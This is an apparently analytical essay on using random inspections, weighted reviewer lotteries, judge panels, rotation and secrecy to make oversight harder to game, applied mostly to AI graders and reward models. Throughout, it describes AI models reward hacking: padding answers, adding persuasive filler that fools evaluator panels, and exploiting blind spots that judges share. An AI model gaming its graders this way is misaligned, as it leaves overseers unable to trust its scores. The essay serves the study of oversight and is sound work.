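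There is less evidence that ARMOR deterred anyone. Attacks on airports are so rare that it was hard to evaluate, according to *AI for Social Impact* (2020). Police used it for ten years and seized more firearms and drugs after adopting it, but other changes could explain the increase. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) reports a better test, of a related system called TRUSTS that schedules fare inspections on public transport. In the field, TRUSTS schedules did significantly better than competing schedules, even though the competing ones drew on real-time knowledge.

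An overseer shouldn't inspect at exactly the threshold, because the agent then does equally well by cheating or behaving. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove in *Pure or Unstable* that in almost all games of this kind, if the leader's best commitment is random, the follower has another equally good response that would hurt the leader. In the simple inspection game, the overseer can fix this by inspecting slightly more often. At 12 percent instead of 10, a violation loses the agent 0.2 on average. The overseer needs a larger margin if it is unsure how much the agent would gain from a violation. If that gain, g, is actually 2, the threshold is 18 percent.

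An announcement of inspections also has to change what the agent does. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated almost as often when its prompt mentioned a benchmark as when it didn't, so a model like it may have to learn about inspections from its scores.

### Drawing the judge by lot

Suppose three judges each overlook a different fault and catch the other two. If one judge is drawn at random, a piece of work with one of these faults has a one-in-three chance of passing. But if all three judges overlook the same fault, work with that fault always passes, and drawing at random doesn't help. This is a particular worry with AI judges, which may share many of their errors.

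Whether a one-third chance of getting through is low enough depends on how much the agent loses from a rejection. The draw catches the fault two times in three, so by the inspection formula the agent is better off behaving only if it loses at least half as much when caught as it gains when it gets through. An agent that loses nothing from a rejection might as well try, and one that can resubmit will probably succeed eventually. The lottery also has to cover every court or reviewer the agent could turn to, which Waco's did not.

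An agent that can't choose its judge can still tailor its work to the pool, and it only needs to know what most of the judges like. If two of three judges mistake length for care and one is drawn at random, padding an answer works two times in three.

Training can produce this kind of tailoring without the model forecasting anything. Suppose a developer picks one of three graders at random for each answer. Over thousands of answers, each style of answer earns close to the average of the scores all three would give it. The model therefore learns to write answers that score well on average across the three, much as if all of them had graded every answer. That may be fine if the graders make different mistakes, because a trick that fools only one of them raises the average score about a third as much as one that fools all three. But if all three favor padded answers, random selection still rewards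 padding.

### When a random verdict helps

Inspections and judges can be chosen at random without changing the standard. A more radical idea is to make the decision rule itself partly random, and the theory of strategic classification explains when this helps.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children do better at school if their parents own many books. If a school used this fact to choose pupils, parents would soon buy large numbers of books and leave them unread. The paper describes a game in which a Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people based on their features, such as the number of books at home. A Contestant sees the rule and may change those features at a cost. The Jury wants its decisions to match what people were like before they changed anything, while the Contestant wants to be accepted without spending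 too much.

The Jury can often respond by raising the pass mark. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example in which people have scores from 1 to 100 and deserve to pass if they score 50 or more. Each extra point costs a third of what acceptance is worth. With a pass mark of 50, people whose real scores are 48 or 49 would raise them to 50. With a pass mark of 52, someone at 49 would need three extra points, which cost as much as acceptance is worth, so they don't bother and everyone gets the right result. But people at 50 and 51, who deserve to pass, now have to bear the cost of raising their scores to 52.

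Raising the passing score stops working when no higher score is possible. Suppose there are only two scores, low and high. Half the people have each, and only those whose real score is high deserve to pass. Faking a high score lowers a person's payoff by 0.5, which is less than they gain by passing. If the Jury accepts only high scores, everyone with a low score fakes a high one, so everyone passes and half the decisions are wrong. Accepting everyone or no one is no better, so no fixed rule gets more than half the decisions right.

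A random rule does better here. The Jury accepts everyone with a high score and half of those with a low one. Faking now raises a person's chance of acceptance by only 0.5, which only offsets the effort of faking, so nobody fakes. The Jury is right about everyone who deserves to pass and about half of the others, so it is right about 75 percent of people overall.

The benefit depends on how much effort faking takes. If the effort is c, the Jury has to accept low scores with probability 1 − c to make faking pointless, and its accuracy is 0.5 + c/2. The Jury gets 95 percent of decisions right when c is 0.9, but only 55 percent, barely better than chance, when c is 0.1. A language model can add confident phrases or a few more citations with almost no effort, so a random verdict would do little against that kind of gaming. It may work better against a trick that takes substantial effort.

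The Jury also has to keep its promise to use the random rule. Once everyone has shown their real score, the Jury could increase its accuracy by rejecting all the low ones. If people expect it to do this, they will fake their scores after all. Braverman and Garg prove that, in a broad class of cases, any random rule that beats every fixed rule creates this temptation.

They suggest blurring what the Jury sees instead. In the two-score example, suppose a person with a high score always appears high, while a person with a low score appears high half the time. The Jury can now use the fixed rule "accept those who appear high" and again get 75 percent right, without having to keep a promise to ignore what it knows. An institution may find it easier to limit the information it collects than to ignore information it already has.

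### A weighted lottery for peer reviewers

A lottery over judges doesn't have to give each judge the same chance. Large computer science conferences, which have to match thousands of reviewers with papers, typically let reviewers bid for papers, score how well each reviewer suits each paper, and choose the assignment with the highest total score. A dishonest reviewer can bid for a friend's paper to praise it, or for a rival's to get it rejected. Investigators in one research community found a group of reviewers and authors who had colluded to bid for each other's papers.

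Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, put a cap on the chance that any reviewer gets any particular paper. If S is the similarity score for a reviewer and a paper, and F is the probability of assigning that reviewer to that paper, their program chooses the probabilities to

maximise the sum of S × F over all pairs

so that no F exceeds its cap, no reviewer gets too many papers, and every paper gets the right number of reviewers. A second step draws an actual assignment with those probabilities.

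Suppose a paper needs one reviewer, and the three candidates have scores of 10, 8 and 3. An ordinary program always picks the first. If each candidate's chance of being picked is capped at 50 percent, the program picks the first or the second with equal probability, for an average score of 9. It still never picks the third, who knows little about the subject.

The researchers tested the method on data reconstructed from a 2018 machine-learning conference with 911 papers and 2,435 reviewers. Each paper needed three reviewers. With a 50 percent cap, the assignment kept 90.8 percent of the highest possible total similarity. It could also keep reviewers from the same group, such as a university, off the same paper without losing any more similarity.

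They then simulated one dishonest reviewer who bid for a target paper and against all the others. Under the ordinary method, the reviewer who ranked eighth in similarity to the paper never got it without bidding, but was certain to get it by bidding this way. Even the hundredth-ranked reviewer had more than a 25 percent chance. The cap limited every such reviewer's chance to 50 percent or less.

A 50 percent chance of being assigned the paper may still make a corrupt deal worthwhile. A tighter cap would make the deal less attractive but send more papers to less suitable reviewers. With three reviewers per paper, a 50 percent cap requires at least six possible reviewers for each paper, and a 10 percent cap requires at least thirty. The similarity scores don't measure how much worse the reviews become. Jecmen and colleagues add that no real conference could measure how much manipulation the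 method prevents, because nobody knows which reviewers are cheating. The method also doesn't stop reviewers from making deals after they learn who has which paper.

This kind of lottery would suit audits of AI companies better than a draw with equal odds, because it could favour audit firms that know the subject. But if only two firms do, the cap on each firm's chance of selection can't be below 50 percent unless the lottery includes an unqualified firm.

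### What a lottery costs

Braverman and Garg's random rule accepts one person with a low score and rejects another with the same score. They acknowledge that the law may forbid this by requiring the same outcome for applicants with identical features. The French asylum statistics suggest that assigning judges at random can have a similar effect. Random assignment stopped applicants from seeking out a generous judge, but their chances still depended on which judge they got.

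Random inspections are easier to defend, since an honest person usually loses only some time. They become harder to defend if the overseer inspects rarely and relies on very large penalties. If a violation gains the worker 1 and the penalty is 99, inspecting one item in a hundred is enough to deter it. But if the inspector wrongly accuses an honest worker, that worker also loses 99.

Noise can sometimes make decisions fairer. Braverman and Garg study two groups that are equally qualified, but one finds gaming harder than the other. If the Jury sets a single pass mark to get the most decisions right overall, that mark suits the larger group better. In their example, the smaller group gets less accurate decisions whether its members find gaming harder or easier. Adding enough noise to the scores to stop everyone from gaming makes the decisions equally accurate for both groups, and in some cases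 more accurate overall.

In AI training, the main cost of random inspections is a noisier score. Each of these policies makes a violation worth exactly zero on average when the gain is 1:

| Share inspected | Penalty if caught | Standard deviation of the score for a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 9 | 3 |
| 1% | 99 | about 10 |

The number of scores needed to estimate an average grows with the square of the standard deviation. A model would therefore need about a hundred times as much experience under the last policy as under the first to learn equally well that cheating doesn't raise its average score, and most of its violations in the meantime would succeed.

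GRPO, a common training method, has a further problem with rare, heavy penalties because it divides each score by the spread of scores in its group. Suppose a model writes three honest answers, which score 0, and a fourth containing a violation, which scores 1 if the overseer misses it and −9 if the overseer catches it. The spread is nine times as large when the violation is caught as when it is missed, so after the division a caught violation counts against the answer exactly as much as a missed one counts in its favour.

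With one answer in ten inspected, training would push the model towards the violation nine times as often as away from it, and equally hard each time. To offset this in groups like this one, the developer would have to inspect at least half the answers, however large the penalty. Leaving out the division would bring the threshold back to one in ten on average, but the scores would still be noisy.

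## Do panels and rotation make verdicts harder to game?

If a developer draws one overseer by lot, each piece of work still gets only one overseer's verdict. A developer can instead use a panel, which combines several overseers' verdicts on the same work, so that one overseer's mistake does less damage. Rotation replaces overseers on a schedule, which limits how much the evaluated party can learn about any one of them and how far it can win their favour.

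### What another judge adds

Suppose n judges score the same work, their errors all have the same variance, and the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The variance of the summed errors contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

single-judge variance × (r + (1 − r)/n)

If judges' errors are independent, averaging nine judges' scores cuts the standard deviation of the error to a third of a single judge's. If the correlation r between any two judges' errors is 0.5, averaging nine scores cuts it only to about 0.75 of a single judge's, and no number of judges cuts it below about 0.71. The average of n such judges is as precise as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, which is 1.8 for a panel of nine.

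This formula describes errors on an ordinary sample of work. A developer can use it to find out which of two models writes better summaries, but it can be badly misleading when an agent looks for faults the judges miss.

Suppose there are 100 equally common kinds of fault, and each of five judges misses ten of them. All five judges miss two of the ten, and only that judge misses the other eight. In ordinary work, a panel that decides by majority misses 2 percent of the faults, while a single judge misses 10 percent. The correlation between two judges' errors is only 0.11, so by the formula the panel is worth about three and a half independent judges.

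Even with this panel, an agent that has found one of the two shared blind spots gets its faulty work approved every time, just as it would with a single judge. The panel only makes the search longer. An agent that tries kinds of fault at random needs 50 attempts on average to find one that passes, instead of ten. That might deter an agent that loses a lot with each rejection, but a model in training makes many thousands of attempts.

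A stricter panel approves work only if every judge does, a rule that *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studies for database code. A fault then gets through only if every judge misses it, but the panel also rejects more good work. If five judges each independently approve good work 90 percent of the time, all five approve it only 59 percent of the time. In the earlier example of the skipped check, honest work would then net 1.9 points instead of 5.

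### Reward models that fall for the same trick

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested panels (ensembles) of reward models. They trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seed, which determines a model's starting numbers and its sample of training text. They made five reward models from each language model, again with different seeds.

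The resulting 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary data. But two that came from different base models disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 drafts was best. This suggested that an ensemble could cancel out some of their errors, and it did. The researchers had reward models choose among drafts of a summary and compared the chosen drafts with the language model's usual output. The choices of an average single reward model won 85.3 percent of the time. An ensemble of five from the same base model won 87.3 percent, and an ensemble of five from different base models won 90 percent. (A larger reward model trained on the same human ratings picked the winners, so it may have shared some of the ensemble's errors.)

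Models still gamed the ensembles when the researchers used them for reinforcement learning, and each ensemble rewarded the same habits as its members. An assistant trained to be helpful wrote about half its answers as lists, compared with about 8 percent of the answers in the human ratings. Summaries doubled in length, but a model trained to write factually accurate summaries made them shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

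Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models in an ensemble disagree usefully about borderline answers, but that training pushes a model towards unusual answers, very different from any that people rated. On those answers, the reward models can all be wrong in the same direction.

Reward models from different companies might share fewer errors than five that differ only by seed. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics problems. Its reward was the probability that an evaluator would answer "yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. When the model acted as its own evaluator, its accuracy rose from about 30 to over 90 percent. But with much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had started padding its solutions with phrases such as "the only logical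 conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

The researchers then averaged the verdicts of four evaluators from different families (Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral). The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed in the same way, because the model found empty arguments that most of the evaluators accepted. This is close to a direct test of whether a mixed panel stops an optimiser, and this panel did not. However, the experiment used small models and one kind of task, and a stronger panel might take longer to game.

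*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a result that fits both experiments. Using a larger ensemble of reward models brings the trained model closer to the best one possible if the ensemble's average is right, but if the reward models share a bias, it brings the trained model closer to the one that scores best under that bias.

### Juries of language models

Developers also use panels of AI judges to evaluate finished work. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, then the usual judge, with a jury of three smaller models from different companies. On one set of factual questions, the jury's agreement with human graders was 0.76 and GPT-4's was 0.63, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The jury also cost less than a seventh as much. Telling GPT-4 not to "overthink" raised its score to 0.73, so part of the gap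 came from its instructions.

Later work has been less encouraging. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine leading models from seven families 1,000 items from each of four tests. In two tests, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another. In the third they judged which of two explanations is more plausible, and in the fourth which of two answers is better. Kohli compared the majority verdict with the best single judge, and with a simulation in which the judges made mistakes at the same rates but independently.

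| Test | Majority of nine | Best single judge | If errors were independent | Worth in independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.2 |
| The same task, other sentences (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.4 |
| More plausible explanation (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.5 |
| Better of two answers (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 2.0 |

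On the first test, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, whereas independent judges would almost never all make the same mistake. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.46.

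This is consistent with Verga and colleagues' finding that a jury beats a typical judge. Developers often don't know which judge is best, which makes a jury a sensible choice. Some of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a "wrong" verdict may be a reasonable minority view. But the nine judges were still worth just 2.7 votes when Kohli looked only at items on which at least 80 percent of people agreed.

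Adding judges doesn't solve the problem. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) put 32 models on a panel for the same three language tasks and got the equivalent of about two independent votes. The most accurate judges had been making the same mistakes, but replacing one or two of them with weaker models in panels of five or seven raised the paper's measure of diversity by 25 to 56 percent and made the panels slightly more accurate.

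AI judges from different companies can overlook the same kinds of errors. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) inserted errors into medical answers and had models from three companies grade them. All three models easily noticed wrong treatments but had particular trouble noticing wrong thresholds and failures to ask for necessary information.

### When the judge resembles the model it judges

The model under evaluation may also share the judges' mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. A second set of 349 models also agreed on wrong answers far more often than chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but accurate models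 tended to share errors even when they came from different companies.

A judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges therefore overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company as the judge.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much this affects scores. They had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others, and estimated each judge's similarity to each model it judged by comparing their answers to multiple-choice versions of the same questions. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers to be correct but only 67 percent of a large Llama model's, even though the Llama model had got 51 percent of the multiple-choice questions right and the small Qwen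 model 41 percent.

Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for the models' accuracy (the remaining correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65). Among 130 models, the more capable ones also made more similar mistakes. The researchers note that these are correlations, and that proving a cause would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable.

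Unintentional mistakes that a model shares with its judge aren't gaming, but training against a similar judge rewards them, so it won't remove them. Similarity may also make gaming easier, because the model could predict the verdict by grading the work itself.

The obvious remedy is to choose a judge from another family. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this may achieve little. If two judges accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

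p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 open models, using simple programs that read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation between the two models from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another way of reading the verdicts, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

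Suppose each of two judges accepts 20 percent of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 9.8 percent of false claims pass both judges. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 percent, while halving each judge's error rate at the original correlation reduces it to 4.2 percent. A developer may therefore gain more by making the second judge more accurate than by choosing one whose errors are less correlated with the first judge's.

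Whoever picks the panel also has some control over the result. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found that judges from four model families all favoured their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. In 18.5 percent of comparisons, other panels picked a different winner from the one picked by a panel balanced between the families. A developer could game an evaluation by choosing a panel that favours its model, much as it could by choosing a single evaluator.

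### What happened when companies had to change auditors

Financial auditors have worked under rotation rules for decades. Italy has required listed companies to change their audit firm every nine years since 1975. After the collapse of Enron, which Arthur Andersen had audited for 16 years, the United States required the partner in charge of an audit to step aside after five years, though the firm can stay. The European Union has required a change of firm since 2016, generally after ten years but later in some cases.

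The argument for rotation is that a long relationship makes an auditor lenient, because the auditor wants to keep the client and gets used to its explanations. It also gives the client's managers time to learn what the auditor checks. With rotation, an auditor has a reason to be careful, knowing that a successor will soon go through the same accounts. The argument against rotation is that a new auditor doesn't know the business and has to rely more on what the managers say.

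The evidence on rotating auditors is mixed. Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy found in 2004 that fraudulent accounts in the United States were more likely in the first three years of an auditor's work for a company, and no more likely after a long relationship. Mara Cameran and colleagues found that in Italy the quality of reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a forced change of auditor than later. But Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang found that when audit partners in China were forced to change, auditors made more corrections to companies' accounts in the old partner's last year and the new partner's first.

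These results may all be right. In China the audit firm stayed and could pass on what it knew, so the client got a new auditor without losing the firm's experience. In Italy the firm left and took that experience with it. The American study compares long and short relationships that mostly ended by choice, and auditors tend to drop risky clients, so the long relationships may be with safer companies. Researchers also can't observe audit quality directly, and the indirect measures they use instead can give different results.

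Rotation also leaves the company free to choose its next auditor. Gujarat's three-year limit on auditors didn't stop the false reports, because every new auditor wanted to be hired again.

### What rotation could mean for AI judges

The case for rotating an AI judge is that a model in training adapts to its grader with every score, so the grader's blind spots become more dangerous the longer it is used. Rotation isn't needed to keep the judge from favoring a model through familiarity, because a judge with fixed weights and no memory of earlier cases can't develop that bias.

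Replacing the grader with another copy of the same model does nothing about this, because every copy has the same blind spots. The developer has to change something that affects the verdict, and the instructions are the easiest thing to change. *AgentTune* (2026), a toolkit for training AI agents, draws the judge's instructions at random for each call so that the model being trained can't adapt to one fixed wording. That should stop tricks that depend on the wording, but it is less likely to help with a judge that mistakes confidence for accuracy under any instructions. When Kohli reworded the instructions for all nine judges, their errors stayed as correlated as before.

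Switching to a different model does more, but perhaps less than a developer would expect. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) borrows the idea from military wargames, where handbooks recommend rotating the umpires. AI judges ruled on 378 moves in a scripted exercise, with the dice rolls held fixed. When a judge could set the difficulty of each move freely, running the same judge again changed 14 to 16 percent of the outcomes. Replacing Claude Opus 5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro changed about three percentage points more, a difference that Epstein considers too small to confirm with nine games. Much of the apparent effect of changing judges may therefore be noise. When the judge could only adjust a difficulty set by the rulebook, a second run changed 3 to 6 percent of outcomes.

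The timing of rotation also matters. Suppose a model trains under judge A for a month and then under judge B. If B penalises a trick that fooled only A, the model will probably lose that trick, but it can then learn tricks that fool only B and keep them when training ends. Tricks that fool both judges earn rewards throughout. Rotation during training therefore filters out tricks that exploit an earlier judge's private blind spots, much as a panel does, but leaves those that exploit shared ones.

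Developers can do better with iterated training, in which they collect new ratings of the model's current answers, including any new tricks, and retrain the reward model on them. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated this with a large reward model in place of human raters. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds. In real use, the new ratings would help only with tricks that the human raters notice.

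### Mixing people, models and tools

People seem to make more varied mistakes than AI models do. Kohli estimates that ten human raters are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine AI judges, though the comparison favours people because the human majority defines the right answer. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), five AI markers all gave full marks to 13 physics answers that the human marker gave zero. The AI markers tended to accept vague answers, and accepted some of them even when given the correct solution.

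But people share blind spots too. For example, the raters in Wen and colleagues' study habitually wrote only simple tests, and the programming model exploited this.

Tools that check facts directly can catch what both people and AI judges miss, if someone has foreseen the fault. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), four automatic evaluators scored 2,160 attempts at customer-service tasks. One used fixed rules and no language model, and caught all 11 cases in which an agent committed to an action too early. None of the four beat a simple baseline at judging whether agents had followed company policy, so a rule that works well on one kind of fault may not help with another.

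How a developer combines the verdicts matters as much as whose verdicts they are. If four AI judges and one test program each have a vote, an answer that fools all four judges passes 4–1, even though the program caught the fault. The program should be able to veto an answer for any fault it can reliably detect. The AgentTune toolkit has a similar rule. It caps an answer's score at 0.2 if the answer shares no words with the documents it is supposed to rely on, whatever the AI judge's verdict.

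A lone dissenting judge is harder to deal with because it may be the only one that is right or the only one that is wrong. Some developers leave an answer out of training if the judges disagree about it. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tests such a filter and warns that it could throw out cases where only one judge has spotted a safety problem. Sending disputed cases to a person would cost more, but the person could find out which judge was right.

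Disagreement can't reveal a fault that every judge misses, so a developer also needs a way to check cases where they all agree. Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking each judge about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If two judges accept both statements, they share an error, which the developer can detect without knowing the right answer. The test doesn't catch judges that accept the false statement and reject the true one.

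Known answers can catch those as well. After their panel of four evaluators failed, Rentschler and Roberts returned to a single evaluator and gave it the correct answers to some of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable through long training when the evaluator had answers to 10 percent of the problems, and slipped slightly but did not collapse when it had answers to only 1 percent. A few reliable verdicts did more to prevent gaming than three extra evaluators. The model couldn't see which problems came with an answer, so it couldn't limit its empty arguments to the others.

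## Does it help to keep overseers' identity or criteria secret?

Overseers can keep many things secret besides which problems they know the answers to. A court can wait until the last moment to name the judges in a case, and an examiner can hide the questions or how much each one counts. A regulator can withhold its past decisions. An inspector can publish all of this and still hide the date of the next visit.

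Whether a secret helps depends on who needs the information. A factory owner who wants to obey the law has to know the pollution limit, but can manage without knowing when the inspector will come. An owner who wants to cheat would find the date very useful. Past decisions are useful to both, because they show what a rule means in practice and also where the overseer's blind spots are. (France's ban on judge analytics kept some of this knowledge from the public, while large litigants could still learn it from their own cases.)

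### Why examiners hide the questions

In 1830 Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service shouldn't know which parts of the syllabus their exam would cover, so that they would have to study all of it. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, work out when this kind of secrecy succeeds. One of their modern examples of gaming involves the magazine U.S. News, which ranked American law schools by a published formula. Some schools responded by cutting the number of full-time students to raise their median test scores, or by creating jobs for their own graduates to raise the employment rate.

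In their model, an employee divides his effort between two tasks, and his employer wants both done. The employee finds one task easier, but only he knows which. The employer pays a fixed rate for measured performance on each task. If the rates are public, no choice of rates, or even a menu of them, will get both kinds of employee to work on both tasks. But the employer could also announce two pay scales, one favouring each task, and say that a coin toss will decide which one applies, with the result revealed only after the work is done.

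Suppose the employee has ten hours. If both tasks openly pay $10 an hour, he spends all ten hours on the easier one and earns $100. Under the coin toss, one task pays $20 an hour and the other pays nothing. Ten hours on the easier task earn him either $200 or nothing, while five hours on each earn him $100 for certain. Both choices average $100, but an employee who dislikes risk will divide his time.

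An employee who cares only about his average pay will still spend all his time on the easier task. Ederer and colleagues prove that some public scheme is better for the employer than the coin toss if the employee isn't averse enough to risk. The same is true if the employer knows which task he prefers, or doesn't gain much from having both tasks done. The coin toss also raises the employer's wage bill, because employees usually still bear some risk and want higher pay in return. It is better for the employer than every public scheme of this simple kind if the employee's preference between the tasks is slight enough, or if he strongly dislikes risk and the employer can measure his work accurately.

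This method is unlikely to work on an AI model in training, because standard reinforcement learning favours whatever earns the highest average score, regardless of risk. Under the coin toss, an hour on either task is worth $10 on average, as it was under the public rates, so training would still push the model towards the easier task.

A developer can instead get balanced work with a public rule that scores the model on whichever task it did less of. Under this rule, ten hours on one task and none on the other score zero, while five hours on each score five. Ederer and colleagues leave out more complicated pay rules partly because employees may not understand them, but this matters less when a program calculates the reward.

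### Honest applicants and a secret pass mark

The employee in that model knows both tasks and both pay scales, and only the result of the coin toss is hidden. An applicant who faces a secret pass mark doesn't know the standard she has to meet, which she needs to know even if she is honest. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) study what happens when a bank or another decision-maker hides its rule and applicants try to work it out from other people's results.

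In the earlier example, people deserve to pass if they score 50 or more, each extra point cancels out a third of the benefit of passing, and a public pass mark of 52 gives everyone the right result.

Now suppose the mark is secret and everyone thinks it is 51. Someone at 50 raises her score by one point and fails. Someone at 51 sees no need to raise hers and also fails. If everyone thinks the mark is 53, someone at 50 gives up, because gaining three points would take as much effort as acceptance is worth to her, and someone at 52 raises her score unnecessarily. A one-point mistake in either direction is enough to keep out people who deserve to pass.

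Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as

error rate when applicants have to guess the rule − error rate when they know it

They prove that when secrecy changes someone's result, it always turns an acceptance into a rejection. This helps the decision-maker only if the person didn't deserve to pass, and in that case the public rule would have accepted her by mistake. So secrecy can't rightly keep out more people than the public rule misjudges. If secrecy changes the results of more than twice as many people as the public rule misjudges, most of them must have deserved to pass, and the decision-maker would make fewer mistakes by publishing the rule.

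The researchers tested this on 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, a website where people lend to one another. They looked at six facts that applicants could change, such as how heavily they used their credit cards. When applicants had seen only a few other people's results, secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points. When they had seen 4,096, secrecy still raised it by about 4 points. When applicants had seen few results, the secret rule rejected about half of the qualified applicants whom the public rule would have approved.

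Better information about a secret rule helps less than one might expect, because applicants who adjust their scores end up right at the pass mark, where even a tiny mistake about the rule can make them fail. In a test on artificial data, applicants could estimate the rule almost perfectly from about 30 examples, but the extra error caused by keeping it secret levelled off at around 30 percentage points.

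Prosper also recorded which users knew each other, so the researchers could simulate what applicants would learn from their contacts. In the simulation, one woman would have got her loan if she had left her application unchanged. But the site had rejected all but one of her contacts, so she misjudged its criteria, changed her application and lost the loan. Secrecy does the most harm to people with few contacts, much as a lack of public statistics hurts people who go to court only once.

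The loan experiment measures mistakes against Prosper's own risk scores rather than actual repayment. The bank in the experiment also sets its pass mark as if applicants knew the rule. A bank that could predict applicants' wrong guesses about the rule would do better, but hiding the rule makes those guesses harder to predict. Secrecy does help in some cases, where the price of opacity (the added error from hiding the rule) is negative.

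*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) considers a middle course between secrecy and full disclosure, in which the decision-maker reveals something true but incomplete about the rule. This can give qualified applicants enough information to pass without giving unqualified ones enough to get through.

### One rule for the public, another for officials

The legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen proposed a different kind of partial secrecy in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (1984). He imagined a society in which the public and its officials live in separate soundproof rooms. There, the lawmaker can give the public one set of rules about how to behave and judges another about how to decide cases.

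It seems unfair to punish someone who commits a crime because a gang has threatened him, so the lawmaker tells judges to excuse people in his position. But if the public knew about the excuse, some people might give in to threats too easily or invent them. The lawmaker therefore tells the public only that the act is a crime. In the imaginary society, people try as hard as they can to resist threats, and judges still excuse those who couldn't.

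Real laws are public, but Dan-Cohen thought that some separation exists anyway, because ordinary people seldom learn the details of legal defences. One objection is that the law shouldn't mislead the people it governs. Fuller wanted officials to follow the published rules, and under this arrangement they deliberately don't. The objection has less force when the secret rule is the more lenient one, since nobody who relies on the public rule is treated worse than they expected. A stricter secret rule would punish people for acts they couldn't have known were forbidden.

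A developer could try the same thing by telling a model never to edit a test file while telling the grader not to penalize some edits. This would work badly in training because the model gets the grader's scores. If some edits go unpenalized, the model can learn the lenient rule without reading it.

### When should a court name its judges?

US appeals courts usually assign a panel of three judges to each case, but some announce the panel earlier than others. According to Stiglitz, the D.C. Circuit announces its panels about two months before oral argument and the Eighth Circuit about one month before. Many others do so one or two weeks ahead, and the Fourth, Seventh and Federal Circuits wait until the morning of the argument.

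Naming a panel's judges late makes it harder for lawyers to tailor their briefs to them. The Race to the Bottom, a legal blog, considers this a weak reason for secrecy. A brief written for three particular judges may fail if one of them has to be replaced, and the full court can correct a panel that departs from its views. Secrecy also prevents the public from seeing whether a court has changed a panel's members.

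In a 1998 letter quoted in The Race to the Bottom, Chief Judge Edwards said that the D.C. Circuit named its panels early mainly for the parties' convenience, and that the judges didn't know whether doing so had led to more settlements. Jordan (2007), in *Early Panel Announcement, Settlement and Adjudication*, found signs that the policy encouraged settlement, but called the effect "far from dramatic".

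One possible reason is that both sides learn who is on the panel. If a panel favorable to the plaintiff raises both sides' estimates of the plaintiff's chances by ten points, the gap between those estimates, which can send them to court, stays the same. The plaintiff can ask for a larger settlement, but the parties are no more likely to settle. Naming the panel encourages settlement only if it brings the two estimates closer together.

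Stiglitz treats the date when a court names the judges for a case as one of three things courts can change to make their rulings easier or harder to predict. The date is the easiest of the three to change, because the court doesn't have to ask judges to work differently. But changing it can't help at the US Supreme Court, where everyone knows who will decide nearly every case.

Courts can also choose whether judges sign their opinions. A forecaster learns most when each judge writes separately, as British judges long did, and least when the court issues a single unsigned opinion. A third choice is whether to publish dissents. The Court of Justice of the European Union and France's highest administrative court don't, and Germany's constitutional court didn't until 1971. Without published dissents, outsiders can't see how each judge voted, which is what Stiglitz's model was trained to predict.

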